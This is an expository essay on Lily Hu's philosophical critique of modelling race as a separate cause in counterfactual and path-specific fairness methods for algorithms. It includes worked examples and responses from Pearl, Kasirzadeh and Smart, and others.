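# Lily Hu's critique of race as a causal variable in counterfactual fairness

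## How counterfactual fairness came to treat race as a cause, 2017 to 2019

The philosopher Lily Hu argues that race cannot serve as a separate cause in the models that computer scientists use to check algorithms for discrimination. These models list social facts, such as where people live and which schools they attend, as effects of race, but Hu argues that many of these facts are part of what race is. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), which she wrote with the Yale law professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann, makes the argument about sex and race together. Hu was then a doctoral candidate in applied mathematics and philosophy at Harvard and now works in Yale's philosophy department.

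Hu's critique is aimed mainly at a family of methods that grew out of counterfactual fairness, a criterion introduced in 2017. Under this criterion, an algorithm's decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person's race been different. Applying it therefore requires a model of what else about the person would have changed.

### From parity measures to causal models

Earlier fairness criteria mostly compared statistics across groups. Demographic parity requires an algorithm to make favourable predictions at the same rate for each group. Equality of opportunity requires equal rates only among people with a good outcome, such as borrowers who repay. A simpler rule, fairness through unawareness, keeps race out of the algorithm's inputs. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) pointed out that such criteria can conflict, and that it is unclear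 how any of them deals with historical bias in the data.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of a certain race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that ignores race and prices by colour will unfairly overcharge them. If the relations are linear, the insurer can remove the overcharge by using both colour and race, since the term for race then cancels the part of the colour preference that has nothing to do with aggression.

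Group statistics can also hide discrimination. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) describes an invented hiring dataset in which nearly all the men and almost none of the women have a criminal conviction, and the employer prefers men. The employer hires 5.95% of applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without, which looks close to even treatment. If convictions were assigned at random, the same employer would hire 3.5% of those with a conviction and 12.5% of those without. The employer's preference for men had hidden its strong bias against people with convictions.

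In the textbook case, a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann retell, the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. Whether to compare the overall rates or the departmental ones depends on how the numbers came about, and researchers turned to causal models to represent this process.

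### Structural causal models and modularity

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations in which each equation gives one variable as a function of its causes. Kusner and colleagues take the framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their models contain observed variables, unobserved background factors, and an equation for each observed variable. Researchers draw such a model as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it helps to produce. The Berkeley model has two main equations:

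department = f(sex)
admission = g(sex, department)

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other equations unchanged. A randomised trial does something similar when the experimenter, rather than the patient's history, determines who takes a drug.

This procedure relies on modularity, the assumption that distinct causal mechanisms in a model "should be changeable (in principle) independently of one another", in the words of the philosopher James Woodward, whom Hu and Kohler-Hausmann quote. If setting sex to a new value also changed the function g, the second equation would no longer predict anyone's admission.

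Modularity also lets researchers split the effect of sex on admission into a direct effect, which does not pass through any other variable in the model, and an indirect effect, which here passes through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, they can send every applicant in the model to the mathematics department and compare admissions with sex set to male and to female, which gives the controlled direct effect. Or they can keep applicants in the departments they would have chosen anyway and change only the value of sex in the admission equation, which gives the natural direct effect. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Pearl treats the direct effect as the formal counterpart of intentional discrimination.

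### The 2017 definition, with a worked case

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every value a' that the protected attribute can take,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here P is a probability and A is the protected attribute, here race. The person's actual race is a, and a' is the alternative. X stands for the person's other observed features and x for their actual values. Ŷ is the algorithm's prediction, as distinct from the real outcome Y, which past discrimination may have affected. U stands for the background factors. The subscript A←a' means that an intervention has set race to a' and that everything downstream of race has adjusted. Both sides of the equation have the person's actual features and race to the right of the bar, because these are the evidence about U. The definition thus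 compares a person with a modelled version of the same person, not with someone else who has the same grades.

For example, let GPA = K + 0.2R, where GPA is a school grade average, K is knowledge, and R is 0 for a Black applicant and 1 for a white one. The 0.2 might reflect a school that is hostile to Black students. A Black applicant has a GPA of 3.7.

1. Infer the background factors ("abduction"). Since 3.7 = K + 0.2 × 0, the applicant's K is 3.7.
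2. Change race ("action"). Set R to 1 and leave the grade equation alone.
3. Recompute ("prediction"). The new GPA is 3.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.9.

The two grades come from Hu's 2019 Phenomenal World essay, *Disparate Causes, pt. II*, in which a Black student named Jamal has a white counterpart named Greg. A college that admits everyone with a GPA of at least 3.85 rejects Jamal but would admit Greg, so its rule fails the test. A rule that admits everyone whose K is at least 3.7 produces the same decision for both and passes. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that any prediction that uses only variables not downstream of the protected attribute is counterfactually fair.

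In real applications, nobody observes K. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools and assumed that college grades, entrance-test scores and first-year law grades depend on race, sex and a hidden variable, knowledge (K). Their model estimates a range of likely values of K for each student, rather than the single number in the small case. Predicting first-year grades from K alone produced a root-mean-square error of 0.929, against 0.873 for a model that used every feature, including race and sex. This loss of accuracy is modest, if the model is right. But, as Kusner and colleagues stress, infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, so the equations remain conjectures.

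Counterfactual fairness is also closer to demographic parity than it looks. In the small case, GPA and race together determine K exactly. If K has the same distribution in both groups, a rule based on K will admit both at the same rate. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, responded with *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). The 2017 paper had already noted that parity need not follow when the data leave K uncertain.

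### Path-specific fairness

Under counterfactual fairness, any influence of the protected attribute is suspect. In the Berkeley admissions case, that would include the influence of sex on which departments people chose to apply to, which many writers on the case consider acceptable. Path-specific fairness removes the attribute's influence only along the causal paths that someone has judged unfair.

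Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along "disallowed" paths. They cite a 1996 ruling in which an American appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the ...". In symbols, the outcome in that situation is Y(a, M(a')), where the attribute is set to a and the intermediate variable M, say the applicant's qualifications, keeps the value it would have had under a'. The natural direct effect is the average of Y(a, M(a')) minus the average of Y(a'). The natural indirect effect is the average of Y(a) minus the average of Y(a, M(a')), and the two add up to the total effect. Which paths count as unfair depends on the setting. A fitness test may be a legitimate requirement for a construction job but not for an accounting job, although the two diagrams have the same arrows.

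Nabi and Shpitser build a fair predictor from a probability distribution that keeps the unfair effect within chosen limits and is otherwise as close as possible to the real one. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, objected that this approach loses useful information about individuals by averaging. Their method instead estimates what is particular to each person, then rebuilds each affected feature without the attribute's unfair contribution.

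To show the difference, we add one more variable to the small case: E, the number of years of an elective subject that an applicant chooses to take. Suppose E = J + R, where J is interest in the subject, and the college regards this choice as the applicant's own business, and so as a fair path. The college admits anyone for whom K + 0.1E is at least 3.95. The same Black applicant has taken two years of the elective.

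| | GPA | Years of elective (E) | K + 0.1E | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 3.7 | 2 | 3.9 | Reject |
| Race changed in both equations | 3.9 | 3 | 4.0 | Admit |
| Race changed in the GPA equation only | 3.9 | 2 | 3.9 | Reject |

The rule fails counterfactual fairness but passes the path-specific test. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that the two criteria coincide when every path counts as unfair.

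The table also shows how much more the path-specific test assumes. The middle row requires the equations for GPA and for the elective to stay the same when race changes, so that the same knowledge still leads to the same grades and the same interest to the same choices. The last row requires this too, but it also requires that the modeller can switch off a single arrow out of race while the others keep working, because race has the value "white" in one equation and "Black" in the other for the same person at the same time.

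Nabi and Shpitser offer an intuitive interpretation of such mixed settings, which works when a cause has parts that act separately. Smoking, for example, involves both smoke and nicotine, and a nicotine patch delivers nicotine without smoke. It is much harder to name a component of race that affects only grades, and this is one place where Hu's objections apply.

### Whether race can be a cause at all

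Statisticians and philosophers had argued about race as a cause long before counterfactual fairness methods existed. The statistician Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (which first appeared in 1985), and his colleague Donald Rubin defended the slogan "no causation without manipulation". An experimenter can choose whether a patient receives a drug but cannot assign anyone a race. In *Causation and Race* (2003), Holland concluded that race is, in an important sense, not a causal variable, though it can still help researchers see how the effects of real interventions differ between groups. The National Research Council acknowledged the difficulty in *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), which said that researchers must translate their experimental results before drawing causal conclusions about discrimination.

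The philosopher Clark Glymour disagreed with Holland in 1986, and in 2014 he and Madelyn Glymour published a commentary titled "Race and Sex Are Causes". Pearl agrees with them. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he counts a variable as a cause if other variables respond to it, as height responds to sex, whether or not anyone can manipulate it. He gives the example of air pressure in physics. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas in it, yet drivers speak sensibly about how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. On this account, the do operator describes an idealised change without specifying how anyone would bring it about.

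Kusner and colleagues sided with Pearl, calling it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes. They described an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions that might each be feasible alone but would be impossible to carry out together.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (2021), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger later put the issue more precisely. Weinberger argues that what matters is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties, not whether changing it is practically feasible. If changing someone's race changed everything else about them, it would arguably make no sense to ask whether race had caused an outcome or was merely evidence for it. Hu's objection is of this kind, so Pearl's answer to Holland does not resolve it.

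### Thin and thick constructivism

How far race can vary on its own depends partly on what race is. Most participants in this dispute are social constructivists, who hold that races exist because of social practices, not biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* describes several versions of this view. Thin constructivism takes a race to be a group of people sorted by ancestry and by superficial traits such as skin tone and hair texture. Other versions also emphasise the experiences that a racial label brings, such as trouble hailing a cab in New York, or local institutions, so that a person who counts as Black in the United States might not in Brazil. The philosopher Sally Haslanger holds that a group is a race only if its supposed ancestry marks its members for a subordinate or privileged position.

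Hu calls her own view "thick" constructivism. She holds that to be of a race is to occupy a certain social position (Hu 2022, *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, talk at the University of California, Los Angeles).

The meaning of the equation GPA = K + 0.2R depends on whether one takes a thin or thick view of race. On a thin view, R stands for ancestry and appearance, and 0.2 reflects how a particular society treats people on that basis, so it at least makes sense to set R to 1 while holding 0.2 fixed. On a thick view, attending an under-resourced or hostile school may be part of what R stands for, and 0.2 no longer describes a mechanism separate from race. Not all constructivists draw that conclusion. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race*, a 2022 conference paper, argues that on a broad range of constructivist theories, an individual's race can coherently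 be different while the social practices that define the races stay in place.

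## Hu's argument that race cannot be separated from its effects, 2019 to 2020

Hu developed the argument in two essays from October 2019 and then in the 2020 paper with Kohler-Hausmann. All three build on a law review article that Kohler-Hausmann published in March 2019.

### Kohler-Hausmann on race as a treatment

Courts and social scientists often look for discrimination the way researchers look for a drug's effect in a trial. They compare people who are alike in everything except race and attribute any difference in outcome to race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong, though not for Holland's reason. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and walks around New York as "Mr. White". A shop gives him a free newspaper and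 a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral. As the sketch shows, an experimenter can easily vary the signs of race, but Kohler-Hausmann objects that race is more than its signs.

For a constructivist, race is a system of social meanings, so changing a candidate's apparent race also changes how people interpret everything else about the candidate. Suppose a researcher wants to give a Black and a white applicant the same education. Listing a high-school diploma for both may not make their education seem equal, because segregation has left Black neighbourhoods with worse schools on average, and an employer may discount the Black applicant's diploma. A diploma from a well-known, mostly white school might prompt other assumptions about how the Black applicant got in. Similarly, an employer would interpret the same skirt differently on a man than on a woman.

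Donald Rubin and Jim Greiner had tried to avoid such problems by studying perceived race, the race a decision-maker takes someone to be. Kohler-Hausmann replies that decision-makers do not see race as something added to an otherwise neutral candidate. Nobody would try to measure the effect of "Germanness" on a country by removing Germany's history, language and institutions to see what was left.

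Kohler-Hausmann also makes a moral argument. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for words such as "brutality", which describe an act and judge it at the same time. A shopkeeper who dislikes freckles might charge Murphy for a newspaper and give one to an otherwise identical man without freckles. Murphy would have received the newspaper free if he had no freckles, but few people would call this discrimination in the sense that matters to the law. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert calculated that a certain Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 95% chance if treated as African American. Kohler-Hausmann notes that someone could accept this figure and still deny that the policy was wrongful.

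These cases show that a counterfactual difference does not by itself amount to discrimination, but it may still be relevant. A researcher could keep the causal test and add a moral theory to it. Kohler-Hausmann considers experiments with matched applicants valuable evidence, but holds that they persuade us because we already believe that these applicants deserve equal treatment.

### The résumé study, and Katie and Claire

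For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They took distinctively Black and white first names from Massachusetts birth records, checked in a street survey that people recognised the names as Black or white, and assigned them to the résumés at random. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one résumé in each pair had a Black-sounding name.

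Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. This 50% increase was about the same benefit as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding ones. Kline, Rose and Walters later ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

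The unequal benefit of a stronger résumé fits Kohler-Hausmann's claim that employers read the same credentials differently depending on race. But this pattern alone is not a problem for causal models, because an equation for callbacks can include a term that multiplies race by résumé quality and still be modular. That term lets the effect of each depend on the other.

In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), Hu asks why the 2004 result is disturbing. On the usual interpretation, the study isolated the direct effect of race, since only the names differed. If race is merely a surface trait, the employers' mistake was to let something irrelevant to the job influence them, and discrimination is a form of irrationality. A preference for Katies over Claires would be at least as irrational, and more puzzling, but researchers do not study it. They compare Emily with Lakisha because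 these names evoke the history and social position of two racial groups.

Defenders of the study can agree with much of this, since both experiments could measure a real effect of a name, and history would explain why only one effect is an injustice. Hu's stronger claim, that the study does not measure the effect of being Black, depends on thick constructivism. If being Black in the American labour market partly consists in having less access to good schools and jobs, then applicants named Greg and Jamal with identical résumés differ in only a small part of what race involves. Bertrand and Mullainathan caution that they assigned names, not race, and that their results may not represent the average African American.

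Hu ends the essay with a passage in which Kohler-Hausmann describes an "ideal experiment" that would eliminate the average differences produced by racial institutions. Hu presents this experiment as a way forward that path-specific methods then try to follow. In the original article, Kohler-Hausmann describes it as what the counterfactual model would ultimately require, then rejects it because it would detect only a dislike of physical features that had lost their social meaning.

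### Jamal's three white counterparts

In the second Phenomenal World essay, Hu grants that path-specific methods treat race more realistically. They account for how race has already affected Jamal's record, instead of changing only his name. But they require specifying what his white counterpart's record would look like.

Jamal has a GPA of 3.7 at Pomona High School, where most students are Black. Hu describes three possible counterparts to him, and the choice among them matters. Suppose an employer calls back only applicants with a GPA of at least 3.85, a cut-off that is not in Hu's essay. The employer would reject Jamal.

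| White counterpart | School | Adjustment to GPA | GPA | Employer's decision | Same as for Jamal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Pomona | None, as in the résumé study | 3.7 | Reject | Yes |
| Greg1 | Pomona | Average Black–white gap at Pomona | 3.9 | Call back | No |
| Greg2 | Diamond Ranch, a mostly white school nearby | Nationwide Black–white gap | 3.82 | Reject | Yes |

The employer has discriminated against Jamal if Greg1 is the right counterpart, but not if Greg or Greg2 is. With a cut-off of 3.8, Greg2 would also get a callback. If the cut-off were above 3.9, or no higher than 3.7, the verdict would be the same for all three counterparts.

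Hu argues that causal facts cannot determine which Greg we should choose, since each gap is as real as the others. This is only partly right. A causal modeller would reply that the method does not simply add a group average to Jamal's grades. The equation that produced the 3.9 in the earlier example held Jamal's knowledge fixed, and better data could improve such an equation. But data cannot establish whether a fair comparison should keep Jamal's counterpart at Pomona or move him to Diamond Ranch. That depends on whether employers may fairly count the effects of an applicant's school against him.

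Hu concludes from this that moral judgments about outcomes "inform the structure of our causal diagrams, not the other way around". If a path-specific analysis gives results that we consider fair, we will take them to confirm our choice of which paths are unfair, which is circular, and otherwise we will choose other paths. Hu's example is Stuyvesant, an elite public high school in New York that had admitted fewer than ten Black students. Hu thinks that deciding whether this was unfair requires asking what such schools are for and how much racial balance matters in them, and that a causal diagram adds little.

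Causal analysis can sometimes change our moral judgments. In Nabi and Shpitser's hiring example, anyone who looked only at the outcomes would have missed the employer's bias against people with convictions. Hu accepts that causal thinking can inform judgments about racial equality. That position fits this case better than the claim that moral judgments shape causal diagrams but are never shaped by them.

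### The argument of 2020

The essays did not rule out that a better choice of paths could save the causal approach. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann went further in 2020, arguing that it is a mistake to draw sex or race as a separate node in the first place. Sex is their main example, and they extend the argument to race mostly in passing. They cite counterfactual fairness as one of four causal approaches to fairness, but do not discuss its definition. In outline, they argue as follows:

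1. A causal diagram treats sex and its supposed effects, such as choice of department, as separate things. Modularity allows researchers to change one link between them while the others stay the same.
2. The diagram therefore implies that sex would remain the same category, with the same influence on admissions, even if its links to those effects changed.
3. But many of the supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category.
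4. Changing what a category consists of changes the category, and possibly its influence on other things.
5. The links are therefore not modular, and sex has no direct effect that researchers can separate from the rest.
6. Discrimination is a special kind of wrong because it acts on the social meaning of a category. A model that separates sex from this meaning cannot identify discrimination.

The claim that sex partly consists of its supposed effects relies on a distinction between causal and constitutive relations. A cause precedes its effect, as when someone throws a rock and a window then breaks. Constitutive relations hold at a single time. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms bonded in a certain way make up a water molecule rather than cause it.

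The main illustration is Catholicism. Belief in the resurrection, papal infallibility and Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to draw them as its causes or effects in a causal diagram. Suppose a researcher replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday synagogue services for all Catholics. If the diagram were modular, Catholicism would keep its meaning and would still produce infant baptisms and belief in papal infallibility.

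Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to the Berkeley case, in which the admissions gap between men and women vanished within departments. The standard diagram lets a researcher ask how sex would affect admission if men and women applied to mathematics at the same rate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that mathematics is "a male-y thing" because more men apply and decision-makers associate the subject with men. If as many women applied, mathematics would no longer have this meaning, and an admissions committee might see female applicants differently, which would change the effect represented by the arrow from sex to admission.

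This objection does not require a constitutive relation, though. The applicants a committee sees one year may shape its attitudes the next. The diagram would then be missing a causal arrow, which a modeller could add by giving each year its own variables.

The moral step of the argument relies on an example about earlobes. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be unfair, but it would not raise the same concerns as sex discrimination. In a society that steers people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities, however, the same rejection would contribute to a wider pattern of disadvantage, and there would be reason to prohibit it. The example explains well why social meaning matters morally. But the officer's aversion influences the decision in both societies, and a causal model could detect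 it in both.

### Pearl's reply to earlier critics

Others had already criticized modularity on different grounds. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *Modularity* that the assumption can fail and generally does. In a 2007 book, she gave the example of a carburettor, in which several causal laws depend on the shape of the same chamber, so an engineer cannot change one law without changing others.

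Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replied that an intervention is a symbolic operation and need not be physically possible. For example, two falling objects have accelerations a₁ = g and a₂ = g, where g is the pull of gravity. Nobody can change g for only one object, but someone can grab the first and stop it, which replaces its equation with a₁ = 0 and leaves the second equation alone. Likewise, Pearl wrote, testing the effect of gender on hiring requires changing only what employers believe about an applicant's gender, not the gender itself.

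Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer in a footnote that a social category becomes something else when we try to isolate it. Similarly, if we remove a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, what remains is no longer water, and we cannot assume it behaves like water.

This is a good answer when the change would destroy the thing being studied. A molecule with only one hydrogen atom would not be water, even if someone wrote an equation for it. The Berkeley case is different because a woman who applies to the mathematics department is still a woman, and real committees consider such applications.

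### One person or a whole society

The authors concede something similar about individuals. They imagine a Catholic named Clara who rejects Pope Francis and has not attended Mass since she was six. Clara's missing Mass doesn't change what Catholicism is, but a papal declaration that popes are fallible would. In another footnote, they warn against confusing what constitutes a social category with what makes someone a member of it.

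Counterfactual fairness concerns what an algorithm would decide about a particular person, such as Jamal, if he were white and society still treated Black and white people as it does now. Changing one person's race in a model does not change the social meaning of race, just as Clara's absence from Mass does not change Catholicism. So although some changes would alter a category's meaning, this does not show that researchers cannot model a change to one individual.

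Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that individual cases matter here only as evidence about general relations between categories. The equations in a causal model are general in that the same equation applies to each person, but they need not predict what would happen if everyone changed at once. A university degree may greatly increase one worker's pay, even though it would do less for each worker if everyone had one. Economists can estimate the benefit to one worker without assuming that it would stay the same if everyone graduated.

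The 2020 argument is strongest against questions about large social changes. One of its examples comes from epidemiologists, who had proposed asking what effect race would have if Black families and neighbourhoods had the same distribution of income and status as white ones. Being Black might mean something quite different in such a society, and present-day data would be a poor guide to the effects of race there.

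To rule out counterfactuals about one person, the authors would need to show that Jamal's own schooling, grades or neighbourhood are part of what makes him Black. This is implausible for any one of these features, since a Black student at Diamond Ranch is still Black, but more plausible for all of them together, along with how other people treat him. If none of these were typical of a Black person's life, a thick constructivist might doubt that Jamal still occupied the social position of a Black person. Path-specific methods are more exposed to this problem than counterfactual fairness because they hold some of these features fixed when they change race.

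### Constitutive diagrams

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not want researchers to abandon formal models. They agree with Pearl that researchers should state their assumptions openly, and they propose "constitutive diagrams", which would show how social practices, beliefs and relations make a category what it is. These diagrams would help answer another kind of counterfactual question, about how the meaning of a group would change if some of these elements changed. In the Berkeley case, someone might ask what it would mean to be a woman in academia if people no longer associated mathematics with men.

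The paper only sketches its proposal. It contains no constitutive diagram of sex, race or even Catholicism, only the causal diagrams that the authors criticise. They argue that papal infallibility is not modular if it is part of what Catholicism is, but they do not say how to establish that it is. They also offer no equivalent of the do operator, with rules for working out what follows from a change. They add that researchers would still need a moral theory to decide which ways of treating a group are fair. A bank that accepted their argument would have reason to distrust a causal test of its lending algorithm, but would not yet have another test to use.

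## Ambiguous direct effects, a related critique and the first defences, 2020 to 2023

*Direct Effects*, which Hu published in Phenomenal World in September 2020, examines the direct effect of race, which many studies of discrimination try to measure. It opens with a 2018 report on policing by the National Academies of Sciences, which noted many racial disparities but little data on whether race influences policing "in a causal sense". The report gives the example of an officer who stops a Black pedestrian but not a white one. The Black pedestrian may have seemed nervous, been in an alley at night, or matched a suspect's description. Researchers try to remove such differences and measure the remaining disparity. Hu argues that the size of this remainder depends on choices that data cannot settle.

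### Two diagrams of one labour market

Hu's example is the effect of race on wages, part of which comes from a racially segregated labour market. In what Hu calls the "Complex" diagram, a worker's position in that market is a separate node between race and wages. The "Simple" diagram leaves this node out, and a single arrow from race to wages covers the whole effect. A modeller can reasonably leave the node out, just as a diagram of how a match causes a fire can leave out oxygen.

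Some invented numbers, which are not Hu's, show why the choice matters. Suppose that race makes a difference of $10 an hour to wages. As before, R is 0 for a Black worker and 1 for a white one. L is the worker's job grade, and B and C stand for everything else that affects grade and pay. The Complex diagram has two equations:

L = B + 3R
wage = C + 2L + 4R

White workers are three grades higher and each grade is worth $2, so $6 of the gap passes through job grade and $4 does not. Substituting the first equation into the second gives wage = (C + 2B) + 10R, which is the equation for the Simple diagram.

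| Diagram | Total effect of race | Effect through job grade | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | $10 | Not shown | $10 |
| Complex | $10 | $6 | $4 |

Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about this labour market and still report different direct effects. If they take the direct effect to measure discrimination, they will also disagree about how much discrimination there is. Adding a node for neighbourhood might shrink the $4 further. Hu writes that with enough nodes the direct effect disappears, "and along with it all reasonable complaint of racial discrimination".

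Hu expects statisticians to find this banal, since they know that adding variables to a model can shrink the coefficient for race. They could add that both figures are correct. The $10 is the whole difference that race makes, and the $4 is the difference it makes between workers in the same grade. But no one can decide from statistics alone which of these to call discrimination. That depends on whether a segregated labour market counts as part of the wrong or as background. Hu is right about this, and the point holds even if one rejects thick constructivism.

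The ambiguity of direct effects is a weaker objection to causal models than to equating discrimination with "the" direct effect. Path-specific methods already require someone to judge which paths are unfair. Counterfactual fairness avoids this particular ambiguity because it rules out the influence of race along every path, and the total effect is $10 in both diagrams.

### What the direct effect is supposed to measure

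Hu finds two accounts of discrimination behind these studies. On the negative account, discrimination is whatever effect of race remains once the modeller has taken out all the indirect effects. This account is ambiguous in the same way as the diagrams. On the positive account, discrimination is a particular mechanism, usually racial animus (dislike of or prejudice against a racial group). Animus does not depend on how the diagram is drawn, but the standard methods do not detect it. They produce a remainder, and the researcher then asserts that animus explains it. Hu thinks most researchers want both accounts at once. They use the idea of animus to decide what to control for, and then interpret what is left as animus.

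Hu argues that even in the résumé study, where nothing seems left to control for, it takes background knowledge about racial injustice to interpret the results as animus against Black people and not merely against people named Jamal. The researchers also matched Greg and Jamal on the contents of their résumés but not on their favourite colours or pets, because they had a view about what employers should take into account. Hu accepts the gap in callbacks as evidence of discrimination, but considers equal treatment of identical résumés a low standard for employers to meet.

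Legal disputes follow the same pattern, with opposing experts often comparing P(outcome | X, race = Black) with P(outcome | X, race = white), where X is everything they consider relevant. They mostly agree on how to calculate these probabilities but disagree about what belongs in X. Hu objects that they present this as a technical dispute about confounding or omitted variables, when it is partly about which people an employer or police force ought to treat alike.

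Researchers have a third option, which is to choose a comparison for stated moral reasons and measure it without claiming to have isolated animus. Random assignment shows that the names changed the callbacks, whatever the employers' motives were. Hu's essay is compatible with this use of causal methods, as long as researchers defend the comparison openly.

### Race in a world with equal incomes

In the essay's last objection, Hu applies the argument of the 2020 paper to research on policing. Some studies estimate how much of the racial disparity in police killings would remain if Black and white people had the same distribution of income. The matching claim in the wage example is that the gap would fall to $4 if Black and white workers held the same grades, which assumes that the 2 and the 4 in the wage equation would not change. Hu again doubts that race would work in the same way, or even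 be the same thing, in such a world. Hu thinks racial categories consist partly of material subordination, so analysts who attribute part of a disparity to class instead of race misunderstand both.

A researcher can avoid the prediction by comparing Black and white people who have the same income today. Such people exist, and any gap between them is a fact about present society. But this comparison cannot show what would happen if incomes became equal, or that class matters more than race, which is how Hu says analysts typically interpret such results.

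### Kasirzadeh and Smart on counterfactuals in general

Hu criticised causal modelling. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart of Google took on a wider target. They consider together what makes a counterfactual true and what social categories are, two questions that philosophers usually treat separately.

According to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "If Suzy had not thrown the rock, the window would not have shattered" is true if, of the possible worlds where Suzy does not throw, the window stays whole in those most similar to ours. Causal modelling replaces this ranking of worlds with equations. In both approaches, someone must decide which facts to hold fixed, then change one fact and work out the consequences.

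Identifying the most similar world is easy enough in examples about rocks and windows. Kasirzadeh and Smart contrast these with the case of Nora, a Latina applicant who earns $40,000 and is refused a mortgage, and ask whether she would have got it had she not been Latina. Suppose, to extend their example, that the lender looks only at income and requires $60,000. If Nora earns the same in the most similar world, the lender refuses her there too. If her family's history, schooling and salary change along with her ethnicity, the lender might approve her. Lewis's guidance for ranking worlds, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, does not help to choose between these two. Pearl has suggested that people agree on such matters because they share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people see society from different standpoints, and that a theory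 of psychology would not settle the ethical side of the choice.

Kasirzadeh and Smart make their argument about social categories by eliminating views of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves them nothing to vary. Constructivists such as Haslanger define race for the purpose of fighting injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that race in this sense cannot be varied independently of that purpose. They conclude that "perhaps" the only view left for counterfactual fairness is one that reduces race to biological attributes, a view they consider scientifically outdated.

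This argument needs more support, because the purpose for which people define a category does not determine whether someone could have belonged to another one. Legislators may define "tenant" to protect tenants, and it still makes sense to ask whether a tenant would have had to leave if she had owned the house. The list also omits thin constructivism, which does not treat races as biological kinds. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while everything else about the person stays the same, but in the 2017 definition, whatever lies downstream of race changes too.

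Their extension to explanations is more original. A lender that uses an opaque algorithm might tell Nora that she would have received the loan had she earned $60,000. Methods for producing such explanations often search for similar cases and need no causal diagram, so an objection to modularity does not apply to them. But the problem of choosing a similar world does apply when the explanation is that Nora would have received the loan had she not been Latina. If ethnicity is one of the algorithm's inputs, a programmer can change that entry and run the algorithm again. This is useful for showing how the algorithm uses the entry, but it does not show what would have happened to Nora.

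Kasirzadeh and Smart end with ten sets of questions for designers. These include which view of race a system adopts and why, whom the designers consulted, whether the verdict changes under the other theory of counterfactuals, and what is lost when race is treated as a random variable. Designers and scholars from other fields would then decide together whether to use counterfactuals at all.

This advice is milder than Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's 2020 conclusion that a causal diagram should not have a separate node for race, and milder than Kasirzadeh and Smart's own elimination argument. If that argument were sound, a designer who answered the questions honestly would have to adopt a biological view of race or give up the method. The advice makes better sense if some views of race permit the counterfactual and designers need to say which view they hold.

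### How fairness researchers defined race

According to both critiques, researchers leave their assumptions about race unstated. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) provide some evidence on this in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*. They studied 60 papers that discussed race and fairness at FAccT, a leading conference on the subject, between 2018 and 2020.

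Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice of racial categories. That figure slightly understates how often researchers justified their categories, because 24 of the papers never formalised race and another 12 left the categories for users to fill in. Of the remaining 24, which used specific categories, 9 gave a reason. These 24 papers used 14 different schemes, most often a division into Black and white, and only three disclosed how they classified multiracial people. Some reasons were about convenience, such as an algorithm that could handle only two groups. One paper had no data on sensitive attributes and used "the first binary feature" in the dataset as a substitute.

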